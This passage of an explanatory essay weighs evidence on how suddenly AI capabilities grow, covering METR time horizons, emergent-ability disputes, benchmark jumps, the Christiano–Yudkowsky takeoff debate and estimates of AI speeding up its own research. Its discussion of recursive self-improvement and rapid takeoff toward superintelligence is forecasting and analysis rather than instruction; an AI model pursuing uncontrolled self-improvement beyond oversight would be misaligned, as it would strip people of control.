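Other long-range forecasts did better than 14%. Nearly half of Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts from 1967 came true in time, and a separate assessment in 2011 judged 13 of 18 long-range predictions correct. With only 18 predictions, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Part of the difference is probably due to how strictly the graders treated dates. Kahn and Wiener's innovations could arrive at any time in a window of about 33 years, which is a much easier target to hit than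 a particular year.

Scores also depend on who does the grading. A panel scored Kahn and Wiener's list, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, considered the method reasonable enough not to repeat the work. A futurist and colleagues scored their own forecasts at about 67%, according to the futurist's post on the blog Hinesight.

In two of the studies, forecasts about computing were more accurate than the rest. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Fye and colleagues found the same pattern for computers and robots, but could not tell why from their data. Discussing the 1967 list, the economist John Kay writes that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much progress in materials, transport and drugs, and too little only in electronics. He suggests that this one exceptional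 industry has led people to exaggerate how fast everything else is changing.

Wise also found that predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which bears directly on the slow-then-sudden argument. Seba's forecasts for electric cars fit this finding. Batteries became cheap even sooner than he expected, but most buyers in 2025 still chose a car without a plug.

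## How sudden AI capability gains have been

Researchers usually measure an AI system's capabilities by counting how many tasks it completes. The count can jump even when the system improves steadily, because a long task offers many chances to fail. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and every step has to be right, a 50-step task succeeds with probability p^50. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the task's success rate from 0.5% to about 60%.

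Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of steps and its error rate halves every year.

| Year | Errors per step | 5-step task | 50-step task | 500-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 59% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 77% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 88% | 28% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 94% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 97% | 73% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 98% | 86% | 21% |
| 6 | 0.16% | 99% | 92% | 46% |

The length of task that the system completes half the time doubles every year, from about 7 steps to about 440. Someone who tested it only on 5-step tasks would see modest gains that soon tailed off, while someone who used 500-step tasks would see almost nothing for three years and then a takeoff.

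The formula is crude because it assumes that all steps are equally hard, that they fail independently and that the system never corrects a mistake. An AI that checks its own work can do much better on long tasks than p^50 implies.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic explains much of an argument about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones lacked it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In one example, a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero up to a certain size, and then their scores rose sharply.

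*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes apparent jumps in ability to the way tests are scored. A test that requires an exact match gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so a model can get more digits right without its score rising. Under a metric that measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. In a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit. Schaeffer and his colleagues also made image-processing models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a similarly harsh metric.

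Later work found that scoring explained only part of the sudden jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models scored no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain quality, even under metrics that gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) showed that such jumps can be partly predictable. Extra training on a task made the jump appear in weaker models, which let the researchers estimate where it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

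An all-or-nothing score still suits many uses. A bank transfer needs all ten of its digits to be correct, so a smooth improvement in digit accuracy can produce a sudden improvement in usefulness.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tracks AI progress by task duration. It pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

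log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are 0 when the chance of success is 50%. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 0. A two-hour horizon does not measure how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks near that length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure therefore came from tasks it could not do at all, which the p^50 formula does not account for.

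*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. It found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace may have increased since 2024. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, although the horizons differed widely.

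The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), gives new results for public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

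The growth rate is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. By May it was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but some of their human times are also estimates.

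METR also added tasks that a computer cannot grade automatically, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago, so its bar must be somewhat lower than producing a useful design.

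### Crashing waves or a rising tide

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), points to much more gradual progress. The researchers wrote realistic examples of each of 6,648 job tasks from a US Department of Labor catalogue, had 41 AI models answer them, and collected 60,845 ratings from people with experience of the job. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

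The models succeeded 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. Each tenfold increase in the time a human needs for a task lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27. When Mertens and colleagues applied the same method to METR's data, the drop was 1.08. The table shows what these slopes imply for two AIs that both complete 60% of six-minute tasks.

| Human time | Success with MIT's slope | Success with METR's slope |
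|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 60% | 60% |
| 1 hour | 53% | 34% |
| 10 hours | 47% | 15% |
| 100 hours | 40% | 6% |

When an AI's success rate falls steeply with task length, it is good at short tasks and nearly useless at long ones. As its horizon lengthens, it takes over progressively longer tasks. People who do work of a given length see the AI go from usually failing at that work to usually succeeding, while its success at other work changes much less. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. When the curve is flat, success rises slowly on tasks of every length at once, like a tide.

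In the threshold model, if the horizon grows tenfold a year and the slope is 1.08, success on tasks of a given length rises from 10% to 90% in about four years. METR's curve for any single model may be steeper, because combining models of different ability flattens the fit, and a steeper curve would make the rise faster. With MIT's slope and rate of progress, the same rise takes about twelve years.

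The horizon in the MIT data doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's. When the success curve is nearly flat, a small rise in success moves the 50% point to much longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

### Why the two studies disagree

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. METR's tasks include some that take a person only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones changes METR's slope only slightly, to 0.99. Workers may misjudge how long their tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but their typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the whole gap.

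They think the most likely reason is that METR's tasks, such as finding a bug, are more clear-cut, while office work is more varied and has many acceptable answers. But in their data, the slope for computer and mathematical jobs was 0.29, almost the same as for all jobs, so the subject of the work cannot be the main difference.

The form of the tasks probably matters more. In the MIT study, each task was a scenario of around 150 words that contained all the necessary information, and the AI had to answer in no more than 700 words. METR's agents had to carry out the work, often by producing software that passed an automatic test. A short written answer about a week-long engineering job has fewer points at which one mistake ruins the result than the job itself, which has many. Mertens and colleagues reply that a word limit should hurt long tasks the most, which would make the curve steeper,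 and that most answers were well under the limit. Their reply addresses the word limit, but not how much of a week's work a written answer can represent.

A flat curve could also mean that how long a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites the MIT result as a case where time does little to predict success. AI might then still go quickly from failure to success on individual tasks, in an order unrelated to their length, while the average success rate rose slowly. The MIT survey could not easily detect this because only five models answered each example.

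The study's most important limit is that the newest model its raters judged came out in August 2025, although they were still working in July 2026. The results are good evidence that progress on short written work was gradual up to the third quarter of 2025, but they don't cover models released since.

### Fast rises since late 2025

Scores on two newer tests have risen much faster. One, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules and goal the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

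The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also reports about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

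On a log-odds scale, a gain from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 50% to 67%, which allows a rough comparison with the MIT study.

| Test | Period | Success rate | Gain in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, tasks of about 1.5 hours | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2025 | 60% to 70% | About 0.35 |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 to November 2026 | 2.5% to 41.3% | About 3.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March to November 2026 | Under 1% to 70.3% | Over 8 |

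Part of this difference comes from how people choose tests. A benchmark is most useful to researchers when current models fail it, so scores on new benchmarks tend to start near zero, and the benchmarks that AI soon masters become famous. ARC-AGI-3 also covers one narrow kind of problem. The gap between 70.3% and 100% for the same model shows how much a score can depend on the tools and instructions around it.

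The Remote Labor Index is harder to dismiss because clients paid for its projects, but it measures only freelance jobs that a customer can hand over with a brief. Much ordinary work depends on knowing the company, the existing code and what a manager meant in earlier conversations.

AI companies have begun to measure their models on that kind of work too. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and calculates that estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates implied. The growth rates are uncertain because the METR-style figures in this comparison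 are extrapolated from another index and four months is a short period. But the factor of 2.3 in METR's measurements is too small to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold.

The fastest progress has come where a computer can check the answer. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and they can do this cheaply at large scale when software can check whether an attempt succeeded. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speedup on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools, but it had too little early data to be sure.

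### Steady on one axis, explosive on another

Charts of AI progress, like charts of solar power, can look steady or explosive depending on the vertical axis. These are the 50% horizons of five models. The first comes from Nguyen and Fithian's account of METR's data, and the last is roughly a working week.

| Model | Time horizon | Gain in hours | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | – | – |
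| o3 | 110 minutes | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | 3 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours | 28 | 1.7 |

The last step is more than twice as large in hours as all the earlier ones combined. When steps are measured in doublings, the largest is from GPT-4 to o3, which took about two years, and the later ones are similar to each other in size.

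A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same space, but some doublings may be harder to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty for AI rise with human time along any curve, and their model predicted results on tasks not used to fit it better than METR's straight line did. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. An AI could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little real improvement, but the next tenfold gain, to 5 hours, took much more. The curve may have other flat or steep stretches beyond about 30 hours, where their data ended.

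They also estimated each AI's ability directly from which tasks it completed, much as examiners score a test whose questions vary in difficulty. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic axis. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar method to combine many benchmarks. The leading models' scores on such an index rise in a nearly straight line, but converting the scores into hours of human work turns that line into an increasingly steep curve.

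Both charts measure capability indirectly. A watt is the same amount of power on any solar panel, but the size of a point on an ability index depends on the formula the statisticians chose. Hours of human work are easier to interpret, particularly for an employer who pays by the hour, though a 40-hour task is not obviously ten times as hard as a 4-hour one. Anyone who claims that AI progress is exponential or speeding up therefore needs to say which measure they are using. The drop in METR's doubling time from seven months to under four is a real acceleration on a logarithmic axis, but it does not show that an underlying quantity called intelligence is growing twice as fast.

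### Which gains were sudden

Among these measures, benchmark scores give the strongest evidence of sudden gains. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from nearly 0% to 70% in eight months, and the Remote Labor Index went from one project in forty to two in five in about a year. Digital cameras took six years to go from 10% to 90% of camera shipments. This comparison favors AI, because benchmark scores show only what models can do, while camera shipments show what people bought. The change in Jones's office example was just as fast and involved real use, but only for one task.

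The time horizon has grown very fast, but without a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one of the biggest surprises. The longest horizon rose from about 5 hours with Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. At one doubling every seven months, that gain should have taken almost nine months, so it came about six months early. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, and even at 66 hours the model would have been only about two years ahead of the trend.

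AI Impacts' ten-year cutoff suits ships and bridges better than AI. A metric that doubles every seven months grows about 145,000-fold in ten years, so a single model would have to extend the time horizon by more than that to count as a discontinuity.

Evidence up to August 2025 shows AI improving quickly but gradually across a broad range of written office tasks. Mertens and colleagues calculate that AI would complete 88% to 97% of those tasks acceptably by 2030 if it kept improving at the same pace. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. More recent evidence suggests that progress is speeding up instead. For example, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before.

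Forecasters who extended the older trend in time horizons underestimated progress. That trend implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra guessed 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Date | Size | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling: just under 20 hours by the end of 2026 | Yes | A few months early | Too low; about 40 hours by November | Missed the acceleration |
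| Cotra, January 2026: 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Yes | A few months early | Too low, but close to the top of the stated range | Allowed for some acceleration |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026: 88% to 97% success on written tasks by 2030 | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due | Predicts a gradual rise |

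## What historical analogies can say about abrupt AI progress

The history of technology has led some people to expect steady progress in AI and others to expect a sudden leap. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, argued about this at length in late 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes the main exchanges.

### Precursors and critical points

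Christiano argues that if engineers can make a very useful machine this year, they could probably have made a slightly worse one last year, and people would have wanted that one too. An AI that transforms the economy should therefore come after weaker AIs that had already changed it a good deal. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's gradual takeoff would be far faster than the Industrial Revolution. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

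Yudkowsky replied that some systems have a critical point. In a nuclear chain reaction, each neutron leads to an average of k neutrons in the next generation. If k is 0.999, the reaction has almost died out after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.001, it has grown 22,000-fold. Raising k smoothly from the first value to the second would therefore cause very little change at first and then an explosion.

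He also cited human evolution. Humans evolved from chimpanzee-like ancestors in about seven million years, little more than 1% of the time since the first complex animals appeared, yet only humans went on to build spaceships. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year.

Christiano answered that natural selection had not favoured chimpanzees for doing science, so scientific ability could improve very quickly once related skills began to help animals survive. He argued that AI companies, by contrast, work hard to make their models useful and would already have taken any easy step that made the models ten times better. He similarly explained that AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, was far better than earlier Go programs because few people had been trying to build one. Christiano expected fewer such jumps once investors had put trillions of dollars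 into AI.

Some of Yudkowsky's examples are weaker than they look. The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly, but planes needed years of gradual improvement before they could cross an ocean. Nuclear weapons are a much better example because no weaker version came first. AI Impacts' list of past jumps shows that such cases exist, but it can't show whether AI will be one of them. Astral Codex Ten calls this exchange of examples "reference class tennis" because either side can always respond with another technology.

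The two men struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, because both expected steady growth for some time. They eventually bet on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely than the other did. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. That favours Yudkowsky a little, but we can infer very little from a contest for school students about whether a later system will suddenly outperform everyone at everything.

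### Capability and use

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. The paper separates inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the slower process by which organisations change how they work. When factories adopted electricity, for example, owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors.

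Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of hospital software for predicting sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about capability, particularly whether a far more powerful AI could appear without a nearly as powerful one before it. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with both mainly about how people will use AI. Christiano's forecast involves both capability and use because it concerns world output, which depends on what people do with AI as well as what it can do. Yudkowsky objected that regulators might keep self-driving cars off the road until after AI had become dangerous, in which case changes in output would not be an early sign of danger.

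Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption fits AI companies poorly. A hospital has to protect patients and satisfy regulators before it relies on a new model, but the company that trained the model can use it in research the same day. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore do little to slow AI research directly, though it could reduce its funding.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI differs from every other technology in this comparison because AI models can now do some of the work of finding improvements for their successors. Digital cameras did not help engineers design better ones. Solar power had a feedback loop between sales and costs, but people still had to find the improvements.

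To see why the strength of this loop matters, suppose the first round of research adds one unit of capability and each later round adds r times as much as the one before.

| r | Total gain after 10 rounds | Total gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.98 | 9.1 | 32 |
| 1.02 | 10.9 | 85 |
| 1.2 | 26 | 45,000 |

There is a critical point at r = 1, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. But the first ten rounds look almost the same just above and just below it, which fits Christiano's claim that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. How sudden the change feels depends on how long a round takes. In a bomb, a generation of neutrons lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second. If a round of AI research takes two months, ten rounds take 20 months, which gives people time to notice.

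Yudkowsky expects the rounds to get shorter. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would still have to wait for experiments and training runs, which take computer time.

The best evidence on the loop so far comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods of analysis give estimates from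 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

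The public data can be read in other ways. Epoch AI found that the earlier acceleration across the industry came around the time companies introduced reasoning models and used reinforcement learning more heavily. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Scores for unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

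*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Capability depends on computing power and algorithms. If computing power normally supplies half of the progress and grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both work and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments do not speed up, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much work. Cotra allows for other assumptions and for ideas getting harder to find, and puts the required speed-up at roughly ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

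Small changes in the starting figure greatly change this result. If progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the same steps increase work a little over threefold, before allowing for harder ideas.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages. Better AI does more research work, more work increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first stage. They are less decisive on the second, because a shortage of chips for experiments could still limit what extra work achieves. Some economists had expected that shortage to prevent even the speed-up that has already happened, so the strictest version of their argument now looks wrong. Davidson remains unsure whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation.

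### The break in OpenAI's training record

METR's other November analysis uses *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures and proposed that AI developers use the measure for shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models, all tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

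At the later rate, the loss would have fallen by about 0.117 between February and November. The same drop would have taken more than five years at the old rate, so it came roughly four and a half years early. Even this striking break is less than half the size AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity, and it was spread over several models.

The cause of the drop is uncertain. METR points out that standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would have suggested a slowdown. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says METR should have considered an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that followed as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, much of the drop is delayed progress by human researchers, and the rate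 should slow once OpenAI has caught up. This fits well with the flat stretch before the drop, when the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes. The same post reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error.

Models became far more capable during those flat years, so the loss misses a lot. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that the loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

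The reverse has happened since the break. Loss is falling seven times faster than before, but two broader capability indices have stayed on their old trends, so what models can do has not improved seven times faster. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use extra output, the text they produce while working on an answer.

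This also bears on Yudkowsky's dispute with Christiano. Yudkowsky had long argued that a smooth curve for text prediction is of little use if you don't know which abilities appear at which point on it. After seeing OpenAI's chart, he said that nobody had predicted this. Christiano answered in 2021 that he could forecast jobs, revenue or benchmark scores directly, and that anyone who rejected all of those should propose another measure. That demand is fair, but it doesn't help with an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

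### Easy to copy, expensive to run

A company can copy a trained model almost instantly, while factories had to build every camera, panel and car. Most customers also already have a phone or computer to use it on. The slow growth of production that limits the speed of substitution in Mercure's curves therefore does not apply to the software.

Comparisons with earlier infrastructure booms do apply to the machines that run AI, because even a million copies of a model are of little use without chips and electricity. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on data centres, power systems and chips from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S.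 Economy* (2026) that demand from data centres had already pushed up the price of memory chips.

Testing takes time too. A computer can check a proof or a program quickly, but a new drug has to go through trials, and a company that wants to replace its accounting system has to find out whether the new one makes expensive mistakes. These limits will probably slow the use of AI more than they slow software research, where most tests run on computers.

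### Forecasters underestimated AI, but not yet its economic effects

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted in six months usually took six to 18 months.

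| Forecast | Did it happen? | Date | Size | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | Yes | About 28 years too late; September 2026 | No figure | Missed the rapid rise |
| Todd, 2025: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Yes | At least a year too late | Far too low; 94% by September 2026 | Too gradual |
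| Most panel members: AI completes 3-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Yes | About eight months too late | Too low | Missed the acceleration |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Yes | About five months too late | Too low; $100 billion by July | Too gradual |
| Todd: leading AI companies earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Not yet due | Not yet due | Probably too high | Probably too abrupt |
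| Most forecasters: no large effect on GDP or employment by now | Yes | Right | Right | Right so far |

Todd blames part of the error on uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Many of his own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The forecasts all cover one short period of acceleration, so their errors are not independent. If progress had slowed, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Todd also graded his own forecasts along with the others, although he reported his misses.

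A more ambitious scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff they described would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. Progress at that pace is still very fast, but it does not show that the takeoff will follow.

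Wise found that past forecasters were worse at predicting a technology's effects than the technology itself. Todd's results for AI so far show the opposite, perhaps because it was fairly easy to predict that the economy would carry on as usual for 18 months.

The economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. Most of the equipment is imported, and imports do not add to GDP. The gain is about 0.6% if the accompanying stock market boom is included (Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*). These figures come from one economic model and cover the effects of spending and share prices; they do not measure how useful AI is. Furman treats productivity separately and finds signs of improvement, but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also found small effects, in work they mostly finished in June. AI use was growing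 rapidly, but most firms used it lightly or not at all.

According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), Furman expected in July that American productivity growth would rise from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%, rather than the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. He thought that perhaps a tenth of firms had learned to use AI well, that most had not adopted it on a large scale, and that others had become temporarily less productive because they were paying staff to work out what to do with it. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predict. It does not count strongly against Christiano or Yudkowsky, since Christiano expects faster growth later and Yudkowsky thinks a sudden leap may come before any faster growth appears in the statistics.

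### Comparing AI with the earlier cases

Cameras, solar panels, electric cars, fusion, headsets and 3D printers differed in ways that a forecaster could often have checked in advance. The table applies the same questions to AI.

| Question | AI in late 2026 | Closest case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a steady metric? | Yes, but its units are disputed | Chess programs | Good on past growth, poor on what comes next |
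| Is there an early market? | Yes, a very large one | Solar panels | Strong |
| Do buyers keep using it? | Apparently | Digital cameras | Fairly good |
| Is the incumbent improving slowly? | Yes, unless people use AI themselves | Horses on farms with tractors | Mixed |
| Are the complements in place? | For individuals, but not for most firms | Electric cars | Good |
| Is the ceiling known? | No | 3D printing | Weak |
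| Does progress feed on itself? | Yes, but nobody knows how strongly | None | Fair for a speed-up, weak for a runaway |

Chess is the closest analogy for how AI progress is measured because a chess rating, like an AI capability index, measures performance against other players or tasks instead of a physical quantity. But a chess rating shows directly when a program will start beating grandmasters, while no AI index shows when a model will be able to run a company's accounts. A smooth trend is therefore less useful for AI than it was for chess.

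The biggest difference between AI and fusion is that AI has an early market. Companies can earn money from a model that fails at half of its tasks, and this revenue helps pay for the next model. Solar power grew in a similar way, but the industry took decades to earn what AI companies now earn in a year.

Revenue is also reasonable evidence of repeat use, because AI customers mostly pay by the month or by the amount they use. A headset, by contrast, counts as a sale even if the buyer leaves it in a drawer. Some AI revenue comes from firms that are still experimenting and might stop. Records of how much the same firms spend two years after they start would be more convincing, and AI companies must already have them.

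In AI's case, the incumbent is often a person. People do not become 10% more productive every year on their own, but unlike horses they can use the new technology. The economist Ilian Mihov told 冯 that hospitals now want more radiologists because each one can read far more scans with AI's help, although people once expected AI to make radiologists unnecessary. Radiology could still be in a temporary stage, like the decades when farms used both tractors and horses.

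Missing complements have slowed AI adoption mainly inside organisations. Firms have to give a model access to their records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and reorganise work around it. Electric cars similarly depended on charging, and they spread very unevenly. Furman estimates that a tenth of firms already benefit a great deal from AI, which suggests that its adoption could be just as uneven.

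The ceiling is the hardest to judge. A perfect benchmark score is a ceiling only for the benchmark. Total wages are a possible upper limit on AI's market, but they are as loose a limit as total manufacturing was for 3D printing. They could even be too low, since AI can also do work that nobody would have paid a person to do, as in Jones's example of the extra questions from new staff.

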